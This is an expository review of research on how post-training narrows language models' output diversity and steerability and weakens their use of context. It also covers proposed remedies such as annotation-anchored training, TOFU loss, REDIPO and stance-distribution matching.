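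When a model's correct answers become less diverse, repeated sampling becomes less useful. Karouzos and colleagues compared a single answer with a majority vote over 16 answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models with similar accuracy. On algebra problems, RL-Zero's mathematics variant and a Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49 per cent. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero variant, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to expose.

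### Suppressing the written reasoning

Think models might give similar answers because the format of written reasoning leads them to the same conclusion, or because SFT changed the probabilities of the answers themselves. To distinguish these explanations, Karouzos and colleagues left the weights unchanged and inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so that the model answered immediately. If the format were responsible, removing it should restore the lost diversity.

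Removing the reasoning did not increase output diversity on most tasks. On GSM8K, semantic diversity was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, while accuracy fell by 18 per cent. On HumanEval, diversity fell from 0.117 to 0.060 and accuracy fell by 32 per cent. The Instruct models write no separate reasoning, yet their outputs became just as narrow. Karouzos and colleagues therefore conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the models' weights.

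They also state that suppressing the reasoning restored diversity on no task, but their own figures for summarisation don't fit this.

| Summarisation task | Base model | Final Think model | Final Think model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, removing the reasoning restored most of the lost diversity. The restored diversity may be of poor quality, because the summaries became much worse on CNN/DailyMail, where the rate at which a judge preferred them to the references fell by 48 per cent. The conclusion about the weights is therefore well supported for mathematics and code but less certain for summarisation. Answering without reasoning is also unusual for models that had always reasoned first, and the test doesn't measure how varied the reasoning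 itself was.

If the loss is in the weights, a full remedy probably has to change the training, but prompting can still recover part of the diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested two prompting methods on released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. One asked the model for ideas before the final text, and the other asked for several different responses in one conversation. The second method in particular increased diversity, but neither raised it to the base models' level.

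### Separating the choice of content from the writing

Springer and colleagues propose a way to prevent the loss, which they call annotation-anchored training. It treats a response as the result of two choices. The model first settles on the content $z$, such as the topic, place and characters of a story, and then writes text $y$ that expresses it. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a response is

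$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z),$$

where $R$ is the probability of choosing the content and $Q$ is the probability of the text given that content. Ordinary SFT changes both. It teaches the model to write like a good assistant, but it also teaches it to choose the same few topics and characters as the example responses. Springer and colleagues want the new $Q$ from SFT together with the old $R$ from pretraining, which covers a much wider range.

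In an ordinary model, $z$ is implicit, so training cannot treat it separately. The method therefore writes the content as a short list of tags in front of the text. Each tag has a type and a value, such as "location: Paris". The types include topic, domain, entity, action, location, time, sentiment and style. For a novel passage in which a Mrs. Sinclair tells another family she must leave for the city, the tags include family relationships as the topic, literature as the domain and departure as the action. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, wrote all the tags.

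### Training and sampling with annotations

Springer and colleagues first add tags to the pretraining data. They split each document at its blank lines and put tags before every piece, so the model learns to predict the tags from what came before, and then the text from the tags. About 40 per cent of the mixture was general web text, 12 per cent Reddit, 10 per cent a collection of instruction tasks, 9 per cent news and 8 per cent books. The rest came from Wikipedia and pages it cites, mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The annotated models trained on the same total number of tokens as the comparison models, including tags, so they saw somewhat less actual text.

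For SFT, Springer and colleagues used Tulu 3, a public set of about 939,000 examples, and added tags between each prompt and its response. They masked the tags, so the model reads them but the training loss counts only the tokens of the response. The model thus learns to write responses that fit the tags, but is not trained to predict the tags that are common in the SFT data. In 0.3 per cent of examples, the loss also included the tag types (but not their values) to keep the format stable.

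At inference, the model reads the user's prompt, generates tags, and then writes a response that follows them. The user sees only the response. Repeated samples should differ because the model draws new tags each time from probabilities it learned mainly in pretraining. In one published example, the ordinary SFT model began a story about a young girl named Alice in a moonlit cottage. An annotated model first generated the location Baghdad and the name Mir Hussein, then began a story that includes him, though the prose is rather muddled.

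Masking only partly protects the tag probabilities. The same weights produce both tags and responses, so an update meant for the responses can also change the tag probabilities.

### Results for annotated training

Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch. For each size, they compared annotated training with ordinary pretraining followed by ordinary SFT. In their main test, they asked the models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including genre, location and the main character's name. They measured diversity as the average entropy of these labels. The last row of the table is calculated from the first three.

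| Training | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary pretraining and SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotated pretraining and SFT | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

With annotated data, the largest model lost about a sixth as much diversity as with ordinary SFT. This result is the main one in the paper's summary, but the benefit was much smaller at 1 billion parameters. Models trained on annotated data also gave more diverse responses to three sets of chat prompts, using an embedding-distance measure like the one in the Olmo study.

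The gain in diversity came with little loss of accuracy. On nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, the 2.5-billion-parameter models averaged 62.3 per cent with annotations and 62.4 per cent without. On GSM8K, they scored 36.4 per cent with annotations and 35.4 per cent without. Springer and colleagues also had a judge rate the quality of the stories at several temperatures, and the annotated models produced more diverse stories at a given level of quality.

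However, the story measure may favour annotated training, because the tags and several of the judge's labels cover the same kinds of detail, such as places and names, and the same Qwen model wrote the tags and labelled the stories. When Springer and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge instead, the annotated 2.5-billion-parameter model still scored higher at a temperature of 1, by 8.1 to 7.39, but its lead was half as large. Stories can also be repetitive in ways that such tags don't describe. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that models trained with other diversity-preserving methods still lost diversity in their stories' emotional arcs and types of opening.

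To test the explanation directly, Springer and colleagues also trained 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote less varied stories. Annotated models were much less sensitive to the number of topics. When the researchers varied the author's persona instead, the annotated models' diversity hardly changed.

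### Larger models

Before post-training, larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families told more varied stories than smaller ones. After instruction tuning, the larger models' stories were less varied than the smaller models', up to 72 billion parameters for Qwen and 70 billion for Llama. Springer and colleagues suggest this is because larger models fit the narrow SFT data more closely. In support, they found that models that fit the SFT data better were less diverse, and that adding more SFT examples lowered diversity further.

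With annotated training, diversity generally rose with model size on two of the three chat benchmarks. That is encouraging, but the largest of these models had 2.5 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the method would prevent the losses seen at 70 billion. Writing the tags took about three days on a machine with eight H100 processors, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. The time needed for tagging should be less of an obstacle for larger models, because the same tags can be used to train a model of any size.

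### Whether annotation can also repair

As tested, annotated training is a preventive method, since it begins in pretraining. Springer and colleagues also tried adding tags only during SFT, starting from an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model. Diversity reached 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. That is about two fifths of the full method's gain, although they conclude that post-training alone can't provide the benefit. They also left the tags unmasked in this experiment, so the model learned the narrow tag choices of the SFT data. The experiment therefore can't show whether leaving tags out of pretraining or leaving them unmasked mattered more. It also didn't test repair, because it started from a base model rather than a collapsed one.

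The method also requires generating the tags at inference. Without them, the annotated models scored 6.26, 6.48 and 7.01 in order of size, about the same as or worse than ordinary SFT. The preserved variety is in the choice of tags, so a model that goes straight to the response loses access to it. In principle, a user's correction could also change the tags, such as the topic. Springer and colleagues didn't test this, as they compared only the spread of first answers.

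### Changing the SFT loss

Annotation requires new pretraining data. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, instead change the loss that SFT minimises. They identify two causes of narrowing: the model forgets alternatives it learned in pretraining, and it neglects rare patterns in the SFT data. Their Tempered Focal (TOFU) loss addresses each with a separate factor.

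Ordinary SFT minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token, and keeps raising $p$ until it is close to 1. TOFU calculates the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, in which likely tokens are even more likely. If the correct token has probability 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2, sharpening with a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.8 into about 0.94. The push towards the correct token is proportional to the gap between its probability and 1. Sharpening shrinks this gap from 0.20 to 0.06, so training does less to eliminate the alternative.

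The second factor multiplies this push by a weight that is larger for tokens the model finds hard:

$$g(p, \gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the weight is about 1.16 for a token with probability 0.2 and 0.11 for one with probability 0.8, so rare patterns have more influence on training.

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested the loss on models from several families, most with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, in open-ended writing, mathematics, factual knowledge and safety. They report greater diversity with high response quality. Like annotation, TOFU is a preventive measure. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the extra diversity should help later RL explore, which would matter for training feedback, but their tests measure the models' own answers, not their responses to corrections.

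### Repair with answers from the base model

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) presents REDIPO, a method for repairing models that have already been post-trained. It uses the base model as a source of answers that the post-trained model no longer gives.

For each of about 5,500 open-ended prompts, Samuel and colleagues drew 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the post-trained one. The post-trained model then rewrote the base model's responses in its own style while keeping their subject. After filters had removed unsafe and poor responses, the researchers scored each remaining response $r_i$ by how far it was from its nearest neighbour:

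$$D(r_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\, \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j).$$

They paired responses of similar quality, marked the more distinctive one as preferred, and used DPO to train the post-trained model on these pairs. If the responses weren't matched in quality, the model would learn to prefer whatever else distinguished them.

The table gives the average number of functionally distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of repeated sampling.

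| Model | Base | Post-trained | After REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 7.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 7.42 |

REDIPO recovered between 55 and 72 per cent of the difference between the base and post-trained models. Ordinary DPO recovered none, and neither did DivPO, an earlier method that also favours diverse responses but selects them from a fixed set of candidates. When Samuel and colleagues chose the pairs at random, OLMo's score was only 5.76, so most of the gain came from preferring distinctive responses. Prompting the models for diverse answers also worked much less well.

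The repaired models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than before. They mostly kept their ability to follow instructions, although LLaMA's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74.3 to 68.4 per cent.

REDIPO succeeded by supplying answers from outside the collapsed model. Aphale and Liu introduced no new answers when they tried, and failed, to rescue an overtrained model with a KL penalty or label smoothing. The tasks are too different for a clean comparison, but the results suggest that repair needs a source of alternatives. A developer who has kept the base model has such a source. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) also uses the pretrained model for repair, by restoring selected layers.

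Samuel and colleagues measured diversity, quality and safety. One of their benchmarks, MT-Bench, contains multi-turn conversations, but it scores the general quality of the replies and doesn't compare replies with and without feedback. A model whose diversity has been restored might suggest five kinds of monster for a game and still ignore a user who rejects the first.

### Poems from 16 models

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) surveyed a wider range of models, collecting about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. The poems covered 15 forms and 248 subjects. They had 19 models write the prompts so that the wording of any one prompt would have little influence on the results.

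The repetition was obvious only across many poems. Every model used "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66 per cent, and the Ministral 3 models began 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The most frequent 1 per cent of distinct content words accounted for 46 to 62 per cent of word occurrences, compared with 25 per cent in a collection of published human poems. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human collection had only 1,442 poems, and the top 1 per cent of words usually covers more of a larger collection.

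Olmo 3 was the least repetitive family by the study's main measure, the share of distinct content words that two poems with the same subject and form have in common. This averaged just under 10 per cent for the two Olmo models and about 15 per cent for the two smallest Qwen3 models. Olmo is therefore unlikely to be unusually repetitive, at least in its choice of words. However, Karouzos and colleagues found that outputs can vary in wording and still have very similar content.

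All the poems came from instruction-tuned models, with no base models for comparison, so the survey can't show that post-training caused the repetition. A small fraction of each model's rhyming pairs accounted for much of its rhyming, but the models still made rarer choices, each using between about 3,800 and 6,900 different words in nearby rhymes.

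## Models trained toward one side of a value disagreement

Dierking and colleagues trained each model toward one side of a question on which reasonable people disagree, such as how carefully to plan a trip. At many points during training, they measured the model's usual answers and tested whether it could still take the other side on request.

They call the two possible losses default collapse and steerability loss. In default collapse, a model almost always expresses one perspective when the prompt does not ask for any. In steerability loss, instructions to take another perspective become less effective. A developer may well want a narrow default, but a model that has also lost steerability can serve only the users who share that perspective. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues report in *Spectrum Tuning* that post-training can reduce steerability in released models too. These models have usually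 gone through several kinds of training, which makes the cause hard to isolate. Dierking and colleagues instead used a single one-sided signal and varied its strength.

### One question in three tests

The questions came from *CDEval*, an existing benchmark of cultural values. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write its 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, then checked them by hand. Each question offers two actions, which represent opposite ends, or poles, of one of six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures: authority, individualism, uncertainty, achievement, long-term planning and indulgence. One question about uncertainty is "How detailed would you like the itinerary of your trip to be?" The options are to plan specific dates, times and places or to keep the trip open-ended.

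For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each pole, so a training setup usually involved 12 runs. One copy, for example, learns to prefer predictability, and therefore the detailed plan. At each checkpoint, the researchers could ask it the trip question in three ways.

| Test | What the prompt adds | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Nothing | Choose what it would do |
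| Steering | A principle, such as being comfortable with uncertainty, and an order to follow it without exception | Choose what it would do under that principle |
| Recognition | The same principle | Say which option fits the principle better |

The model answers A or B, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two letters, averaged over both orders of the options. The trip question counts as steerable only if the model chooses the detailed plan when the principle favours predictability and the open-ended trip when it favours flexibility. Recognition also requires the right choice for both principles. A model that always picks the detailed plan therefore fails both tests, while a model that guesses would pass each on about a quarter of the questions.

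Training used 1,417 of the questions. The results below come from the other 1,536, which include every question about work and family and a third of the questions about five other areas of life.

In-context feedback works only if information in the prompt can override the model's usual answer. The steering instruction tests this, although it is not feedback on earlier output because it arrives before the model has answered.

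### Longer training

Dierking and colleagues ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and all three showed both losses. The default changed first, with the models choosing the trained pole on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. In Llama-3.1, the share of steerable questions fell from 88 per cent before training to 27 per cent after 48 updates and 0.9 per cent after three full passes. Recognition fell from 76 to 11 per cent.

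The models had learned a general leaning, not just a set of answers. On questions about work and family, two areas absent from the training data, Llama-3.1 chose the trained pole 99 per cent of the time and was steerable on only 1 per cent of questions. It had a clear leaning before training on five of the six dimensions, and on those five its steerability fell faster when the training opposed that leaning.

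The scoring could have distorted these figures, because the models were trained to write out the chosen option in full but tested on answering with a letter. Three of the 12 final Llama models gave almost no probability to either letter, so comparing the letters is a poor guide to what those models would write. However, six others gave the letters at least 80 per cent of their probability, and these were each steerable on at most 0.9 per cent of questions.

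A one-sided signal about style can have a similar effect. *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (Han, 2026) found that SFT toward fuller answers made it harder for users to get a 1.5-billion-parameter model to say less.

### A weaker KL penalty

With DPO and RLHF, Dierking and colleagues could vary the strength of the KL penalty as well as the length of training. A larger β means a weaker penalty, as in the formula for KL-regularised RL, but β values are not comparable between the two methods.

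The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini separate the two losses most clearly. The default collapsed almost completely at every β from 0.5 to 20, but the collapse in steerability and recognition fell from above 80 per cent at β = 0.5 to below 25 per cent at β = 20. A stronger penalty (higher β) therefore prevented most of the steerability loss while still producing the intended default. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of post-training in models with up to 80 billion parameters, found that preference optimisation generally changed models less than instruction fine-tuning did. The DPO runs suggest that such a comparison depends on β.

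For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues trained reward models to favour one pole or the other, then trained Llama-3.1 against them with β between 5 and 1,000. On average, the final models chose the trained pole on 52 per cent of questions at β = 5, 69 per cent at β = 20 and 90 per cent at β = 50. An unchanged model would average 50 per cent, since half the runs train toward each pole. The size of the rewards explains the steep rise. In the reward model that favoured predictability, the typical gap between the two options was 0.24. By the formula for the optimum, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of the preferred option by about 3 when β is 5 and by about 160,000 when β is 50.

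Steerability and recognition fell during RLHF at every β, and faster when β was larger. These multiple-choice figures are less reliable than those for SFT. Llama-3.1 initially gave more than 90 per cent of its probability to the two answer letters, but after RLHF the average was between 13 and 41 per cent, depending on β. The training objective is a likely cause, because its reward and penalty depend only on the relative probabilities of the two options, so both probabilities can shrink together.

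Disagreement among the people supplying the preferences would offer little protection unless they were almost evenly divided. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the reward models still favoured the majority's side on most questions. At β = 1,000, the resulting models chose that side on 93 per cent of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45 per cent reversed, they chose it on 70 per cent.

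### Answers in the models' own words

Dierking and colleagues also removed the options and asked the models to explain their view in a few sentences. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the position in each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The models' default position in these free-form answers shifted even though the training had used only multiple-choice questions. On a scale where 7 is the side the model was trained toward, Llama-3.1's rating rose from 4.00 to 6.09 after SFT.

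The model kept its ability to argue for the opposite pole much longer than its ability to choose that pole's option. A 7 in the table's last column means the model fully adopted the opposite pole when prompted to.

| SFT updates | Steerable multiple-choice questions | Free-form score when steered to the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 5.12 |

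This lag arises partly because a slight preference for the wrong letter is enough to fail a multiple-choice question, whereas the free-form average falls gradually. But this can't explain the third row, where the model almost never chose the opposite pole's option yet still leaned toward that pole, on average, in its free-form answers. In GPT-4.1 mini, free-form steerability stayed high until the last two checkpoints. The damage therefore seems to depend partly on the two-option format. The format also mattered in earlier work by Wang and colleagues, where GPT-4 gave balanced answers in five cases out of six when they removed the options from a sample of their questions.

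After RLHF, models trained with a stronger KL penalty were less steerable in the free-form results, the opposite of the multiple-choice pattern. The average steering score was 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000. Both figures are hard to interpret because the judge rejected roughly a third of the answers at each setting as malformed. Longer training lowered the free-form score at every β, so training length predicts steerability loss more consistently than the KL penalty does.

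### Failures to recognise and failures to comply

A model that chooses the detailed plan after being told to favour flexibility might no longer be able to tell which option is the flexible one, which Dierking and colleagues call a "can't" failure. Or it might identify that option correctly and still not choose it, which they call a "won't" failure. The recognition test is meant to distinguish the two. They count a question as a "can't" failure if the model fails both tests, and as a "won't" failure if it passes only the recognition test.

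By this measure, most failures were of the "can't" kind. At the end of SFT, Llama-3.1 failed to follow the steering instructions on 99 per cent of questions and failed the recognition test on 89 per cent, so roughly nine in ten steering failures came with a recognition failure. The two scores declined at similar rates during training, and steering rarely succeeded on questions where the model failed the recognition test.

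But a model could fail the recognition test and still have the knowledge. A model that could no longer tell the options apart and guessed would pass about 25 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1 scored 11 per cent, which suggests that it often gave the same answer whichever principle it read. The habit of choosing the trained option may have carried over to the recognition question, since both tests show the same scenario and the same two options. If so, the recognition test would misclassify the failure as "can't". The free-form answers also suggest that the knowledge remains, because a model that argues for flexibility in its own words must retain some idea of what flexibility involves.

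The scores before training also fit poorly with the "can't" explanation. Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88 per cent of questions but passed recognition on only 76 per cent. On at least 12 per cent of questions, it followed both instructions without passing the test meant to show whether it can identify the matching answers.

### Repair with recognition questions

Dierking and colleagues then tried to repair the collapsed models. They took the 12 final Llama-3.1 checkpoints from SFT and continued SFT using only recognition questions. Each original training question appeared in four examples, which combined the principle for each pole with both orders of the options. The target was always the option that matched the stated principle. For the trip question, the model learned to pick the detailed plan when the principle favoured predictability and the open-ended trip when it favoured flexibility.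 In these examples, the model was never asked to adopt a principle as its own.

Both abilities returned after a few updates. By the end, recognition on held-out questions had risen from 11 to 94 per cent and steerability from 0.9 to 95 per cent. Steerability was 94 per cent on work questions and 93 per cent on family questions. The models still chose the trained pole on 90 per cent of questions when the prompt named no principle.

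In ten of the 12 runs, the model kept its default, still choosing the side it was trained toward on at least 92 per cent of questions. The model trained toward achievement did so on 74 per cent. The model trained toward tradition and immediate benefits had mostly gone back to long-term thinking and chose its trained side on 35 per cent. Steerability reached at least 77 per cent in every run.

The repair carried over to free-form answers. The average steering score rose to 6.63, above the untrained model's 6.28, but the default moved only part of the way back to neutral, from 6.09 to 5.44. These scores exclude answers that the judge rejected as malformed, which made up about 13 per cent of answers on average and 79 per cent in one run. Anyone using this repair should therefore check that the model can still write normal prose.

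The letter problem also got worse. Seven of the repaired models gave less than a fifth of their probability to A and B. Among the five that gave at least half of their probability to A and B, steerability still averaged 95 per cent, so the main result doesn't depend on the doubtful cases.

This is repair in the strict sense, because the models had lost almost all their steerability before the new training began. Like REDIPO, the recognition training supplied answers that the collapsed models had stopped giving.

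### Why the repair worked

The models lost both recognition and steerability and then regained both, but Dierking and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the changes in recognition caused the changes in steerability. They point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the gain may be transfer between two closely related tasks.

The steering prompt tells the model to select the option that best matches the principle, which is almost exactly the recognition task. Half of the repair examples also have the opposite pole's option as their target, so the training directly raised the probability of answers that the earlier SFT had suppressed. The repair may have restored knowledge of what each principle implies, restored the habit of consulting a principle in the prompt, or just made the model more likely to output the suppressed option. The free-form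 results are evidence against an explanation based on wording alone, because the free-form prompt offers no options and asks the model to write from a viewpoint.

As a control to help separate these possibilities, researchers could train a collapsed model to choose between options using principles unrelated to cultural values, such as preferring the more formal sentence. If the model became steerable on the trip question again, it would have regained the habit of using the principle in its prompt without learning anything new about predictability or flexibility.

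Results from a second dataset are further reason to doubt that recognition controls steerability. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT and the repair with Pew Research Center survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans hold opposing views. The political questions divided very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, and the religious ones divided atheists from Protestants.

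| Stage | Politics: recognition | Politics: steerability | Religion: recognition | Religion: steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 46% | 14% | 42% |
| After one-sided SFT | 33% | 31% | 19% | 32% |
| After recognition training | 64% | 66% | 78% | 78% |

During one-sided SFT, recognition rose while steerability fell, so a loss of recognition can't explain the loss of steerability on these questions. Recognition training still left the models more steerable than they were at the start, while the default stayed at about 90 per cent on the trained side. The evidence that the repair works is therefore stronger than the explanation of why it works. The religious figures come from only 50 held-out questions, compared with 374 for the political figures.

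It is also unclear how far the repair would extend to feedback. Dierking and colleagues stated the required principle in the prompts and never corrected a model after it had answered. A traveller who rejects a detailed itinerary might say only that it sounds exhausting, and the model would have to infer that a more flexible plan is needed.

### Setting the default with a target distribution

Recognition training leaves the collapsed default largely in place. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching (SDM) for developers who want the default itself to cover several perspectives. The developer chooses a target distribution, such as half the answers favouring planning and half favouring flexibility, and training penalises the model for departing from it.

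Let $p(s)$ be the total probability of all answers that express perspective $s$, and let $q(s)$ be the target. SDM adds a second penalty to the objective of KL-regularised RL:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

A smaller $\eta$ makes the new penalty stronger. The penalty depends only on how often each perspective appears, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers within a perspective. Among the answers that favour flexibility, for instance, the model is still more likely to give those with higher rewards.

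Theorem 2 in the paper gives the resulting mix of perspectives. If $p_R(s)$ is the share of perspective $s$ at the ordinary RLHF optimum, the new share is

$$p^*(s) = \frac{1}{C}\,p_R(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta},$$

where $C$ makes the shares sum to one. This is a weighted geometric average of the RLHF result and the target, which the paper calls a geometric interpolation.

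Suppose that planning and flexibility start out equally likely, that answers favouring planning earn 0.3 more reward, and that the target is an even split. With $\beta = 10$, ordinary RLHF produces odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of planning. If $\eta$ is also 10, then $\alpha$ is one half and the new odds are the square root of 20, or about 4.5 to 1. The share of answers favouring planning is then 82 per cent instead of 95. The table gives this share for other settings.

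| β | Ordinary RLHF | SDM with η = 10 | SDM with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 82% | 57% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 88% | 57% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 57% |

With SDM, the odds of favouring planning over flexibility in this example never exceed $e^{0.3\eta}$, however weak the ordinary KL penalty is, so flexibility keeps a share that depends on $\eta$. But that share can be small. With $\eta = 10$ and a very weak KL penalty, the model still favours planning about 95 per cent of the time.

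The working version of SDM uses a judge model, with separate prompts, to decide whether a question is relevant to the chosen dimension and to place each answer on the seven-point scale. The training program keeps a running count of recent scores and adds a bonus to the reward for positions that appear less often than the target requires. If a position should make up 25 per cent of answers but currently makes up 5 per cent, the bonus is $\ln 5$, about 1.6. Because the count combines all the relevant questions, a model could meet the target by always recommending a plan for trips and flexibility for hobbies, without varying its answers to either question.

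Dierking and colleagues tested SDM in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each run, a reward model favoured one side of one dimension, while SDM applied a target to another. The first run rewarded achievement, and its target for attitudes to authority was an even split between the two sides, with no neutral answers. The default on achievement rose from 43 to 97 per cent, and the KL divergence between the answers on authority and their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24.

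The second run rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism. The divergence fell proportionally less, from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers. Many of the questions about individualism also involved indulgence, so the reward and the target partly conflicted.

These results are preliminary. The researchers compared each final model with its starting point, not with a model trained on the reward alone, and they used the same judge to guide the training and measure the outcome.

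Neither run tested steerability, and the theorem does not guarantee it. Dierking and colleagues suggest combining SDM with recognition training, which would address both the model's default behavior and its response to instructions, but they have not yet tried it.

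## Fine-tuning on tasks whose answer depends on the prompt

Dierking and colleagues repaired their models using recognition questions. The models couldn't answer these from habit, because the right option depended on a principle stated in the prompt. Much ordinary instruction data lacks this property, which may be one reason post-trained models neglect their prompts.

### Why known answers teach a model to ignore its context

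Suppose an SFT example contains a passage about France, asks for the country's capital and has "Paris" as its target. A pretrained model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 without using the passage. Since that probability can rise by only 0.05, SFT pushes weakly towards "Paris", and reading the passage would barely reduce the loss. Now suppose the example contains a passenger's itinerary and asks for the departure gate. Without using the itinerary, the model might give the right gate a probability of 0.05. The push towards the right answer is then 19 times as strong, and the model can predict the right gate across many such examples only by reading the itineraries.

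In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that a model's reliance on the supplied context rises and then falls during instruction tuning. They note that the fall starts early, while scores on standard benchmarks are still improving, so it doesn't show up in those scores. As *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises their explanation, the updates mostly strengthen what the model has memorised when it already knows the answers to many training examples.

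### Measuring and marking context-dependence

An earlier study, *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), traced much of the loss to the chat template, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's turn. The researchers hid a sentence in irrelevant text and asked eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and their pretrained versions to retrieve it. Most models made more errors after instruction tuning, but far fewer without the template. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1 per cent of the hidden sentence's keywords with the template and 95.8 per cent without it. The models could still find the sentence, but the template had become a cue to rely less on the user's text.

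Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the weights that a model places on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. The heads they examined put less weight on the user's text when the template was present. Increasing that weight by hand raised Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall to 93.8 per cent, but slightly lowered its score on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic. Attention therefore explains at most part of the loss.

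They then used attention to find training examples that depend on their context. For a response $Y$ and the user's text so far $X$, the score is

$$s(Y)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_h\sum_{x\in X}A_h(y,x),$$

where $A_h(y,x)$ is the attention from response token $y$ to user token $x$ in head $h$ of one middle layer. A score of 0.6 means that, on average, the head most focused on the user's text gives that text 60 per cent of its attention. Only 10 per cent of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT, scored above 0.6. The share was 18 per cent in UltraChat and 23 per cent in WizardLM, two other instruction datasets.

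The score is a rough guide. The user's text includes the question itself, so a response can score highly even if the user supplied no passage. Wang and colleagues note that whether an answer is already known also depends on the model, but in their main experiments they scored all the data with a single 1.1-billion-parameter model.

During SFT, a special marker was added to the instructions that scored above 0.6. At inference, a user can add the same marker when an answer should rely on the supplied text. With the marker, Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT retrieved 70 per cent of the hidden keywords, compared with 34 per cent after ordinary SFT. Accuracy on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, improved in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, though by at most 2.9 percentage points.

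A rating of general chat quality rose in six of the nine combinations and fell in three. The largest fall, from 6.49 to 5.74 out of 10, was in the Llama-2-7B model that had improved so much at retrieval. Wang and colleagues warn that when a marker is attached to a small, unusual subset of the data, the model can also learn to associate the marker with that subset's style. The method is preventive because it changes the SFT of a pretrained model.

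### Short claims and longer passages

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Rewired or Gated?*, that the effect of instruction tuning depends heavily on how the context is written. They gave false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, to models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When the statement was a single sentence, the base models followed it in 65 to 87 per cent of cases and the instruction-tuned models in 22 to 37 per cent. When a longer passage elaborated on the same falsehood, with details such as Messi's selection by an NBA team, both kinds of model followed it in 88 to 100 per cent of cases.

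This change can help, because rejecting an unsupported falsehood is often the right response. But users' corrections also tend to be short and unsupported, so a model that discounts such statements may discount true corrections. Pandere and colleagues tested only false statements, none of which corrected an answer the model had given.

They also found that mostly the same attention heads determined whether a model used its context or its memory, both before and after instruction tuning. Tuning changed how strongly those heads acted. This fits the finding that models recover much of their retrieval ability without the chat template, and it suggests that a repair doesn't have to teach the skill from scratch.

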